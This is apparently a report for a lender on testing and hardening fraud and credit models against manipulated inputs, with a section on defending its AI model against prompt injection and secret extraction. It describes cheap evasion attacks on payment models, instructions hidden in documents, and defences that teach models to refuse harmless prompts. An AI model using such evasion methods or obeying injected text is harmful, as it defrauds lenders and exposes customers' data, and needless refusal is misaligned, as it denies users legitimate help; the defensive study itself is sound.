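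In Kireev and colleagues' test on IEEE-CIS, a public set of online payments, the attacker could change three fields: device type for $0.10, email domain for $0.20 and card type for $20. With a budget of $10, the attacker succeeded 45% of the time, averaged over three kinds of model. That budget didn't cover a new card, so each success cost at most 30 cents. The success rate was nearly 100% against a neural network and at least 50 points lower against logistic regression. The method treats the changeable fields as independent, so it would need an extra step to keep linked fields, such as a loan amount and its instalment, consistent.

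### FraudBench's protocols

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result depends on how rules are treated. It built on work such as *TabularBench*, a general benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, but focused on four financial datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the fields are anonymised |
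| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts |
| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, limits between fields, valid categories |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, permitted ranges |

They drew a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing. The three model families were a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two and logistic regression. The budget was 0.1, which lets a numerical field move by a tenth of its standard deviation. They compared four protocols:

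- A: run the attack without rules and count everything.
- B: run the same attack, then discard the invalid records.
- C1: repair the record after every step of the attack.
- C2: do the same, and freeze every field that the attacker can't change.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one payment in 600 is fraudulent, because a model that approves everything is almost always right. Zeng and colleagues used PR-AUC, which averages precision (the share of flagged cases that are fraud) over all levels of recall (the share of frauds flagged). A random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the fraud rate. They also counted feasible flips, which are changed predictions on records that satisfy every rule. These are the results for CAPGD against the undefended neural network, averaged over three runs.

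| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, A | PR-AUC, C2 | Feasible flips, B | Feasible flips, C1 | Feasible flips, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | Not run | 0 | Not run | Not run |

A tester who generated the Lending Club attacks first and then filtered out those that broke the rules would find about four that worked, and might approve the model. An attack that followed the rules from the start found over 700 times as many. The PR-AUC figures don't reflect this difference because the model's score falls to 0.105 with or without the rules, which is about the lowest score possible when a fifth of loans are in default.

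However, the size of the gap depends on a weak comparison. Zeng and colleagues say they used unmodified CAPGD for A and B, but the published attack already penalises broken rules and repairs records. When Simonetto and colleagues removed only the repair step, the attack on their most vulnerable Lending Club network still cut accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 0.2% for the full attack. The figure of 3.7 shows what happens when an attack ignores the rules altogether. No competent attacker would do that, but the figure is still a useful warning because many off-the-shelf attack programs ignore the rules.

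### Why freezing fields has opposite effects

Freezing fields raised the count on Lending Club and cut it by 95% on IEEE-CIS. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the attacker controls the fields the model relies on. In Lending Club, borrowers choose the loan amount, term and purpose and state their own income, all of which help predict default. In IEEE-CIS, much of the predictive information is in fields that the payment platform produces.

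This explains the fall on IEEE-CIS but not the rise on Lending Club, since an attacker with fewer options shouldn't do better. Dividing each Lending Club count by the share of flips that were valid gives about 2,830 flips under both C1 and C2, so freezing fields didn't produce more flips. Under C1, the program recalculated the instalment but could still break other rules, for example by giving someone more open accounts than total accounts, and about 27% of its flips were invalid. Under C2, every flip was valid, probably because the program couldn't change those fields.

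The low IEEE-CIS count doesn't show that the payment model is safe. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can lower the original category's value only from 1 to 0.9 and raise another's only from 0 to 0.1, so the repair step restores the original category. The attacker could therefore never switch to a different device or email domain, the cheap changes that worked for Kireev and colleagues on the same data. Their model also relied on the three changeable fields, and its accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% when they were hidden.

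### Which model looks safest

Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack to rank the three model families because it works on all of them. Each cell gives PR-AUC under protocol A, then under protocol B.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |
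| CCFD | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first under A and last under B, while XGBoost does the reverse. On Lending Club, XGBoost ranks first under A and the ensemble ranks first under B.

Protocol B is little help to a lender choosing a model. On the three datasets with rules, the neural network scores 0.432, 0.305 and 0.625 under B, and 0.433, 0.308 and 0.626 with no attack. Filtering removed nearly every harmful record, so B mostly ranks the models by their ordinary performance. Protocol A ranks them against an attacker who can submit impossible records. Zeng and colleagues ran C1 and C2 only with CAPGD, which can't attack XGBoost, so the benchmark never tests trees alone against an attacker who follows the rules.

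Even the ranking on CCFD, which has no rules, is unreliable. XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that flips a decision rather than staying within a fixed limit, so it may have made larger changes. Still, a lender that had run only Square Attack would have concluded that attacks barely affected its trees.

### How the defences did

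Zeng and colleagues compared three defences, using C2 where a dataset had rules and A for CCFD. The scores are PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | None | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training, which adds manipulated records to the training data, did best on all three datasets with rules. On Lending Club and IEEE-CIS, the defended network scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended one with no attack. The defended network may be a better model, or the attack may have failed for technical reasons. A lender that sees this in its own results should attack the defended model again with a method that doesn't use gradients.

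Clipping replaces any number more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit, so it was unlikely to stop an attack that moves each number by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also alters legitimate records with extreme values, and in fraud detection a very large payment may be exactly the information the model needs. The ensemble's results are hard to interpret because CAPGD needs gradients and one of the three models in the ensemble has none.

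### Seeds, units and the order of the steps

Three runs are enough for the main Lending Club result, since the gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 is far larger than any plausible variation between runs. They aren't enough for CCFD, whose test set has about 5,700 payments, only about ten of them fraudulent, so missing one or two more frauds can change the score a lot. The undefended network's PR-AUC under attack was 0.598 with a standard deviation of 0.262, and the differences between defences on that dataset are weak evidence that any one is better than another.

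The budget is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the counts, because it doesn't reflect how hard each input is to change. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, the attack can add £2,000 to an income, but an applicant willing to lie can add £10,000 just as easily. Moving an outside credit score by a tenth of a standard deviation might cost the same applicant thousands of pounds. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a first-order stress test and say that future work should use monetary limits.

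Their program also checks the budget too early. It brings each field back within the limit, then recalculates the instalment without checking the distance again. Suppose the standard deviations are £10,000 for loan amounts and £280 for instalments. Cutting the amount from £10,000 to £9,000 uses the permitted 0.1 standard deviations, but the instalment falls by £33.21, or 0.12 standard deviations. The overrun is small and costs the borrower nothing, but the protocols didn't have quite the same budget, although Zeng and colleagues claim they did. The combined attack from Simonetto and colleagues avoids this by checking the rules, the decision and the distance again at the end.

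FraudBench counts any changed prediction as a success, even one that makes a reliable borrower look like a defaulter, which no applicant would want. The lender's limit applies to correct declines that become approvals, so the lender can't compare its results with the 2,832.3 figure.

### The lender's procedure

The lender can draw up its test from the applicant's line in its threat model.

1. List the fields an applicant can change, and freeze the rest.
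2. Price each change at the lowest cost to any likely attacker.
3. Write the rules as code that repairs a record after each change. At the end, put the record through the checks that real applications face, and work out the total price again.
4. Attack only correct declines, and aim for approval. If the model has gradients, start with a gradient attack and use a search on the records that survive. For trees, use the price-based search and at least one attack that needs only decisions.
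5. Report the loss of accuracy and the feasible attacks together.

With invented prices, the first three steps might produce this table.

| Field | What an applicant might do | Price | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Overstate it | Free up to 20%, then £150 for forged payslips | Whole pounds |
| Employer | Name a friend's firm | £50 | The firm appears in the company register |
| Loan amount | Ask for less | £1 per pound given up | £1,000 to £25,000; recalculate the instalment |
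| Term | Choose 60 months instead of 36 | Free | Terms on offer only; recalculate the instalment |
| Purpose | Choose another | Free | Exactly one |

The longer term would add about £1,390 in interest to a £10,000 loan at 1% a month. That would deter an honest borrower but not someone who never intends to repay, so the table lists its cost as zero. Changes to the amount need separate treatment because borrowing less, unlike overstating income, makes repayment easier, and the lender may be right to approve the smaller loan.

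The lender also needs enough cases. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 past customers defaulted and the model would correctly decline 600 of them. If the lender sets aside a fifth of its records for testing, it can attack only about 120 of these declines. Even if every attack fails, the true success rate could be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below the lender's limit of 1% takes about 300 attacks without a success. The lender can test all 600 declines by training the model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the records each time and attacking the declines in that fifth.

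A test shouldn't combine its results into a single score. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a tool that produces such a score and gives implausible records less weight. Its formulas, however, reduce a record's weight only after the record has moved beyond a set distance. A record with two loan purposes but few other changes would count in full, even though the lender's system would reject it.

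A useful report would show that PR-AUC fell from 0.41 to 0.37 under attack and that 15 of 600 correct declines (2.5%) became approvals, so the model fails. It would also show that 12 of those 15 attacks cost the applicant no money. If all 12 relied on overstating income by up to 20%, the lender could try checking payslips before retraining the model.

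## Training a model to respond safely to manipulated or abnormal inputs

If a lender's model for predicting loan defaults fails the evasion test, the lender has to decide what the model should have done instead. The correct decision is to reject an applicant who overstated her income and would default. If the model can't always do that, it can at least be stable, giving the same answer whether she states £20,000 or £24,000. Stability alone isn't enough, because a model that approves every applicant is also stable. The remaining option is for the model to abstain and pass the case to a person or a simpler rule.

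### Training against the worst feasible change

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on real records. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(\theta; x', y_i)$$

Here $S(x_i)$ is the set of valid applications that customer $i$ could have submitted within the perturbation budget. In practice, training alternates between attacking the model and updating it.

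1. Take a batch of real records with their outcomes.
2. For each record, search $S(x_i)$ for the version with the highest loss under the model's current parameters. Projected gradient descent does this for a neural network.
3. Give the altered record the original customer's true outcome.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the altered records, usually mixed with unaltered ones.
5. Repeat with a new search each time, because the last step changed the model and the old attacks may no longer be the worst.

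Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loop for tabular data in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. They attack a classifier, update it, attack a separate validation set, and repeat until performance is stable.

If applicant C, who is going to default, can overstate her income by £7,000, the worst version of her application raises the two-field scorecard's loss from 0.80 to 1.01. Adversarial training can narrow that gap only by reducing the weight on stated income, which makes it harder for honest applicants with good incomes and one missed payment to borrow. Checking payslips would avoid this problem. Adversarial training can also make it easier to tell whose records a model was trained on, so the lender has to repeat its membership test afterwards.

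### The peer-to-peer lending study

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* tested this defence on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. The researchers compared logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, here adapted to tables. They used four attacks:

- the fast gradient sign method (FGSM)
- projected gradient descent
- DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary
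- salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random fields to their highest or lowest values and swaps categories

The attacks could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances, credit utilisation, loan purpose and postcode. The study assumes applicants can manipulate all six, but a lender that gets balances and utilisation from a credit bureau would also treat those two as fixed. Each hardened model trained on 80% ordinary and 20% attacked records, with the attacked records coming from either one attack or a mixture. These are the transformer's results, where recall is the share of defaulters it catches.

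| Trained on | AUC, clean data | AUC, FGSM | AUC, DeepFool | AUC, random noise | Recall, clean data | Recall, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean records only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 | 0.759 | 0.505 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 | 0.684 | 0.646 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 | 0.722 | 0.707 |
| Random noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 | 0.725 | 0.467 |
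| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.756 |

The DeepFool attack cut the undefended transformer's recall from 0.759 to 0.505, so it missed about half the defaulters. (An appendix lists 0.602 for what appears to be the same test.) Training on FGSM examples didn't help against random noise, nor did training on noise help against the gradient attacks. Mixed training gave the most even results.

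FGSM training raised the transformer's accuracy on clean data from 82.4% to 84.6%, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the larger models gained robustness without losing performance on clean data. But its recall of defaults fell from 0.759 to 0.684, so it missed 75 more of every thousand defaulters. Accuracy rose because the model declined fewer good borrowers, who outnumber defaulters about four to one. A lender would lose money on this change if a default costs much more than a good loan earns.

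### Why the hardened model did better under attack

The transformer trained on FGSM attacks scored 0.980 on attacked records, higher than the undefended transformer's 0.905 on clean ones, even though manipulation should make borrowers harder to rank. According to the paper, FGSM moves fields by a fixed amount, and the model trained on it learned to recognise this shift.

The shift can identify defaulters because the attacks apparently altered only their records. Each model's accuracy on good borrowers is the same on clean data and under all three gradient attacks. The shift may also have been very large. The attacks could change each field by up to a tenth of its range, and the raw data include an income of $8.7 million. Unless the researchers removed the largest incomes during cleaning, an attack could add about $870,000 to an income, when the median borrower earned $64,000.

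The result also depends on which model the attacks targeted. If the researchers recomputed them against the hardened model, 0.980 would mean that the strongest change they could find didn't work. If they reused attacks made for the undefended model, it means only that the hardened model withstands those old attacks. The researchers don't state which they did, but their logistic regression results show that the attacks were almost certainly made for a different model. In a linear model, an attack computed against that model to gain approval can only raise a defaulter's predicted chance of repayment, so the model can't catch more defaulters than before. Yet the logistic regression trained on FGSM caught 71.0% of defaulters on clean data and 86.8% under attack, so the attacks must have lowered the predicted chance of repayment for many defaulters.

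The researchers describe the smaller gains from DeepFool training as genuine hardening, but these gains have the same problem. The logistic regression trained on DeepFool caught 76.5% of defaulters on clean data and 76.8% under DeepFool, and a fresh attack couldn't have raised the rate either. The neural network showed the same pattern when the researchers repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender. This doesn't rule out the flaw, because repeating the method would repeat the flaw too.

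A fraud ring with a copy of the hardened model would compute new attacks, and the study's results can't be used to predict how well those would work. The defended network in FraudBench also performed suspiciously well under attack. *TabularBench* observes that few researchers have investigated defences for tabular models, so the lender has to produce its own evidence. It should run new attacks on the finished model and make the same changes to the records of borrowers who repaid. If the model starts classifying those borrowers as defaulters, it has learned to detect the attack program instead of judging risk. Adding altered records of borrowers who repaid to the training data, labelled with their true outcomes, removes that shortcut.

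### Certified robustness

Certified robustness means having a proof that changing an input by up to a stated distance won't alter the model's decision. The proof covers every attack within that distance, including ones nobody has tried. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to obtain such a proof.

Interval bound propagation replaces each field with a range and calculates the resulting range at each step of the model. If applicant C can state any income from £20,000 to £27,000, her log-odds of repayment lie between 0.2 and 0.55 and her probability between 0.55 and 0.63. That whole probability range is below the cutoff of 0.8, so she can't get a loan by stating any income between those two figures. The calculation is easy for a scorecard, but for a large neural network it takes special training and a lot of memory, and the ranges can become too wide to show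 whether the decision could change.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any model. It makes many copies of an application, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and takes the most common decision. That decision holds for any change shorter than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $p_A$ is a cautious low estimate of how often the winning decision occurs, $p_B$ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. If incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000 and the lender measures them in those units, the applicant can add up to about £12,800 to her income without changing the result. But switching the loan's purpose changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of 1.41, so the certificate doesn't cover this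 free and easy change.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates don't yet make models secure. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different decision, and that decision may be the correct one. Someone who has already claimed £60,000 instead of £20,000 can get an approval and a certificate that it is stable. In their extreme example, a model that gives the same answer to every input can certify every case. Certificates can even help attackers who see them, by showing how much they have to change an input. Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that some protection is better than none, but worry that organisations will drop other safeguards because of the word "guarantee".

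Cullen and colleagues' main objection applies to live applications, whose outcomes nobody knows. It is weaker when the lender tests past defaulters whom the model correctly declined. For these cases, a certificate proves that no change within its range would have led the model to approve the application, so the lender can count how many declines are safe from, for example, a 20% overstatement of income. For live applications, they find only the absence of a certificate reliably informative, and a lender could treat that absence as one reason to send an application to a person.

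### Inputs that nobody crafted

Many bad inputs are accidents. An applicant types an extra zero, or the data vendor starts sending monthly incomes in a field that used to hold yearly ones. The model's confidence doesn't reveal these errors. If someone with no missed payments enters £350,000 instead of £35,000, the scorecard puts her risk of default at less than 1 in 50 million, because it extrapolates from ordinary incomes to one outside the range of its training data.

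Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Range checks catch the extra zero, but some records are strange only in combination. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which for two fields is

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the distances from each field's average in standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the fields. Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.6. Someone whose income is one standard deviation above average and who wants a loan 1.5 above average has a $D^2$ of 2.3. Someone who wants the same loan with an income one standard deviation below average has a $D^2$ of 7.9. If both fields followed bell curves, only 2% of applicants would exceed 7.8. Real incomes don't, so the lender should set the limit at the distance that 2% of held-out applicants exceed.

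This alarm can flag legitimate applications that are merely unusual. The self-employed diver will trigger it every time, although nothing in her application is wrong. An attacker who copies the typical values of good customers won't trigger it. Neither will a vendor's error that turns one ordinary number into another, which the lender can find only by monitoring many applications together.

For ordinary applicants, the lender can make the model's confidence more trustworthy by calibrating it, so that, for example, 80% of the people given a repayment probability of 0.8 do repay. Suppose a default costs the lender £4,000 and a repaid loan earns £1,000, so it breaks even at 0.8. If 400 held-out applicants scored about 0.8 but only 296 (74%) repaid, those loans lose £300 each on average. The lender can correct this by fitting a curve that converts the model's probabilities into observed repayment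 rates, but the correction holds only while new applicants resemble the held-out ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible outcomes, with a limit on how often the set misses the true one. The lender needs separate limits for defaulters and good borrowers. About a tenth of its past customers defaulted, so with a single limit it could be right about 90% of the time by predicting "repaid" for everyone. To miss no more than 10% of defaulters, the lender would take these steps:

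1. Set aside 199 defaulters whose records the model didn't train on.
2. Compute each one's predicted repayment probability and sort the results from lowest to highest.
3. Take the one at position $(199 + 1) \times 0.9 = 180$. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For each new applicant with a probability of 0.93 or less, keep "default" as a possible outcome.

Applying the same procedure to good borrowers, sorted from highest score to lowest, might keep "repaid" as a possible outcome for anyone at 0.70 or above. The model then approves applicants above 0.93, declines those below 0.70, and abstains in between, where both outcomes remain possible. On average over the random choice of the 199, it approves at most 10% of future defaulters without review. This limit holds even if the model is badly calibrated, though a poor model abstains more often.

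The proof assumes that new defaulters come from the same population as the 199 past defaulters. Someone who has altered her application to fool the model isn't a random draw from that population, so the 10% limit doesn't apply to her. The limit may also fail for people the lender used to turn away, because the lender never learned whether they would have repaid.

### What it costs to send 2% of cases to a person

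If 30% of applicants fell between 0.70 and 0.93, a lender with 50,000 applications a year would have 15,000 to review. Most lenders would start from their budget and review a narrower range around the cutoff. Reviewing 2% of applications would mean 1,000 reviews a year. If each takes 45 minutes and an hour costs £40, the reviews would take 750 hours and cost £30,000.

These borderline applicants have about an 80% chance of repaying, so 800 of them would repay and 200 would default. Approving all of them would earn £800,000 and lose £800,000. If reviewers approve a share $a$ of the good borrowers and a share $b$ of the defaulters, the lender gains

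$$800 \times £1{,}000 \times a - 200 \times £4{,}000 \times b = £800{,}000 \times (a - b)$$

The reviews save the lender more than they cost once $a - b$ exceeds 3.75 percentage points. Reviewers who approve 60% of good borrowers and 50% of defaulters would leave the lender £50,000 better off. Reviewers who can't tell the two apart would leave it £30,000 worse off and delay honest applicants. The lender should test its reviewers on past cases with known outcomes, and check whether a few groups, such as the self-employed, make up most of the queue.

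An attacker can flood the review queue. The lender normally has about 19 applications a week to review, and a fraud ring with 300 identities could add 300 odd-looking ones in one week. If tired staff or an overflow rule then approves applications unread, the ring gets its loans. When the queue is full, applications should wait rather than be approved unread.

Applicants can avoid the review queue just as easily. If the lender reviews everyone who scores between 0.78 and 0.82, applicant C can go straight to approval by claiming an income of £46,300 instead of the £43,700 she would otherwise need. The lender can make this riskier by checking the payslips of a random sample of confident approvals, because an applicant who lies can't be sure of avoiding a check.

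### Teaching the assistant to keep secrets

The lender's assistant has to refuse when one customer asks for another's details, and ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. OpenAI trains its models to do both with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system's instructions highest, followed by the developer's, the user's, and then any in documents or tool results. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

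*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training for this purpose. Each task has a protected instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checks the reply. A second language model writes an attack, sees whether the model being trained resists it, and revises the attack several times. Training then rewards replies that obey the protected instruction. The attacks always target the current version of the model, which apparently was not the case in the lending study. A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing whenever it saw the word "password", so other tasks state that the password isn't secret and count a refusal as a failure.

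They trained GPT-5-Mini this way, with these results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the higher-ranked instruction against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Obeyed the developer over the user in TensorTrust, a public set of password attacks | 76% | 91% |
| Answered harmless requests based on the same set | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

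Human testers still succeeded in almost 12% of their tests, and the model's ordinary conversation got slightly worse. The secrets in these tests were also in the prompt, where an instruction could name them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists attempts to reveal private information among the problems that better ranking of instructions should reduce, but the results don't show that it stops a model from reciting memorised text. A stranger who types the first half of a customer's letter isn't contradicting any instruction. The lender can train the assistant to refuse such requests, but the letters remain in its parameters, and a customer may have good reason to quote their own letter.

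### Instructions hidden in documents

A model trained to resist attacks in one part of its input can still be vulnerable to them in another. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested six versions of a small model trained to resist attacks in follow-up chat messages. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time in the chat and 53% of the time when the same text appeared in a retrieved document. An attack counted as successful only if the model had answered correctly before seeing it and wrongly afterwards.

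The remedy changes where the attack appears during training. It rewards the model for keeping a correct answer when a document contains false evidence, and for correcting a wrong one when the evidence is valid. Training on documents cut the success rate of attacks in documents from 65.5% to 6.1%. Training on both documents and tool results left an average success rate of 13.9% across four channels. These results come from a three-billion-parameter model answering school maths problems, so they are weak evidence about disclosure. But the lender should at least test the same attack in a chat message, an uploaded letter, a customer's file and a tool result.

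*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains models to ignore irrelevant context. In tests, this worked against an attacker that learned from the defended model's replies, but the tests covered only single exchanges, not assistants that open files and use tools.

Training on examples of attacks can also teach a model what attacks look like instead of what they do. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless questions in one prompt. In one test, an undefended Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with StruQ, a published defence, it refused 90% of the time, probably because attacks in the training data usually came last. Adding one word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%. This resembles the lending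 model that recognised a fixed shift, except that here the mistake leads to honest users being refused. A customer who writes "please ignore my previous letter" could be refused because the wording is almost identical to that of a textbook attack.

A defence can also stop attacks by discarding text the model needs to answer questions. Two defences did this in a test in *MINE* (2026). They kept attack success low against an attacker who knew how the paper's own filter worked, but they answered only 6.2% and 9.8% of questions correctly on one dataset. The lender should therefore count correct answers about harmless documents as well as successful attacks.

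Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports the strongest recent figures. In coding tasks, 0.56% of injection attempts succeeded. But the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. With an extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, attempts succeeded in only 4 scenarios. Anthropic had tuned the attacker on earlier models, so one tuned on Opus 5 might do better.

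In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this result and noted that OpenAI had admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of real scenarios, at 95% confidence. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, and a lender's assistant would face different documents.

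Under the lender's threat model, disclosing a single name is a failure, so even a very low failure rate is too high if the assistant can open every customer's file. The lender can instead limit the assistant to the logged-in customer's file, so that a hidden instruction can't make it retrieve anyone else's. Permissions don't protect the letters the assistant memorised during fine-tuning, so the lender still depends on data cleaning and private training to protect those.

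## How privacy protection and resistance to manipulation affect each other

DP-SGD limits how much each customer's record can influence the lender's loan-default model, while adversarial training can increase that influence. A lender that uses either method to fix a failed test therefore has to repeat the tests the model had already passed.

### How hardening a model can expose its training records

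Ordinary training aims for a good prediction on the salaried clerk's record as it stands, while adversarial training aims for good predictions on every version of it within the perturbation budget, such as one with a slightly higher income or a longer loan. The model can achieve this by learning a pattern that holds for salaried borrowers in general. It can also achieve it by fitting the area around this one record, which makes its predictions more confident there than around the record of a similar clerk who was not in the training data.

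Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership attacks on image models trained with six defences. Three of the defences attacked the model during training, and three used proofs such as interval bound propagation. All six made members easier to identify. The researchers measured this by the membership advantage:

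$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times (\text{attack accuracy} - 0.5)$$

Compared with undefended models, the advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on face photographs, twice as large on clothing pictures and 3.5 times as large on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Since the advantage can't exceed 100%, the 4.5-fold difference means that the attack on the undefended face model was right at most 61% of the time.

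One reason is overfitting. A well-known hardened model correctly classified 99% of CIFAR-10's training images and 87% of new ones, while its undefended counterpart scored 100% and 95%. Song and colleagues also found that an attacker does better against a hardened model by querying altered copies of a record as well as the record itself. After adversarial training, the lender's membership test should also query altered copies.

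### When hardening reduces leakage

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) proves that adversarial training can either raise or lower leakage, depending on the perturbation budget and the number of training records, so the trade-off between privacy and robustness isn't inevitable. The proof covers a linear model trained on records whose fields are normally distributed. It measures leakage by the loss gap, which is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records.

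A version with a single field shows how this happens. Suppose the field's true signal is 1, meaning that it averages +1 for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who default, and that individual borrowers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 5. If the model's weight has a fixed maximum size, adversarial training with budget $r$ drops the field whenever its measured signal in the training data is below $r$, because an attacker could cancel it. The loss gap is then proportional to

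$$s\left[\varphi\left(\frac{r-1}{s}\right) + \varphi\left(\frac{r+1}{s}\right)\right], \qquad s = \frac{5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training records and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve.

| Training records | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, budget of 1 | Gap, budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| 400 | 0.00007 | 0.10 | 0.00003 |

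When the budget equals the signal, each record has a large influence because a few can decide whether the model uses the field at all. With 25 records, the model sometimes learns the wrong sign by chance even under ordinary training, and adversarial training makes little difference. Leakage is low at a budget of 2 only because the model almost always ignores the field.

Hayes reports the same dependence on budget and training-set size in image data. However, an average gap, like average attack accuracy, can't show whether a few people are badly exposed.

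### The likelihood-ratio attack on hardened models

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, repeated the comparison with the likelihood-ratio attack, which judges each record against models trained with and without it. They trained 128 models for each method and tested four kinds of adversarial training:

- PGD training, which trains on records altered by projected gradient descent
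- TRADES, which also penalises any difference between the model's answers to a record and to its altered copy
- AWP, which adds small harmful changes to the model's parameters during PGD training, so that the finished model is less sensitive to them
- TRADES-AWP, which combines the two

The values in the table are percentages. "Members" is the share of training images the attack identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes.

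| Training | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10: members | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-100: members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| PGD | 82.2 | 38.8 | 23.8 | 51.3 | 16.9 | 68.6 |
| TRADES | 80.0 | 45.2 | 17.9 | 49.0 | 19.7 | 60.2 |
| AWP | 82.6 | 45.9 | 10.6 | 54.4 | 23.9 | 39.9 |
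| TRADES-AWP | 80.5 | 48.8 | 12.4 | 51.3 | 23.3 | 57.5 |

PGD training nearly tripled the share of members identified on CIFAR-10 and doubled it on CIFAR-100, so Song and colleagues' finding holds under a much better attack. But AWP gave more robust models than PGD training and leaked far less, so a lender doesn't have to accept more leakage with every gain in robustness. AWP's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images was 93%, against 99% for PGD training, and this looser fit may be why it leaked less. On a third dataset, of house numbers, AWP again leaked less than PGD training but was slightly less robust.

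Adversarial training also changed which images were exposed. Images that the ordinary model had already memorised became hardly any easier to identify, while typical images that had been safe became more identifiable. At the lender, the newly exposed customers would be people like the clerk rather than the diver. A tester who rechecked only the customers already known to be exposed would miss them.

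Li and colleagues tried other training methods on shopping records but left out adversarial training, because tables have no standard definition of an adversarial example. The lender can use its list of feasible changes as the definition. An applicant controls only five fields, whereas an image attack can change every pixel, so adversarial training of the loan-default model may expose customers less than these figures suggest. The lender can check this by running the privacy attack on the model before and after adversarial training.

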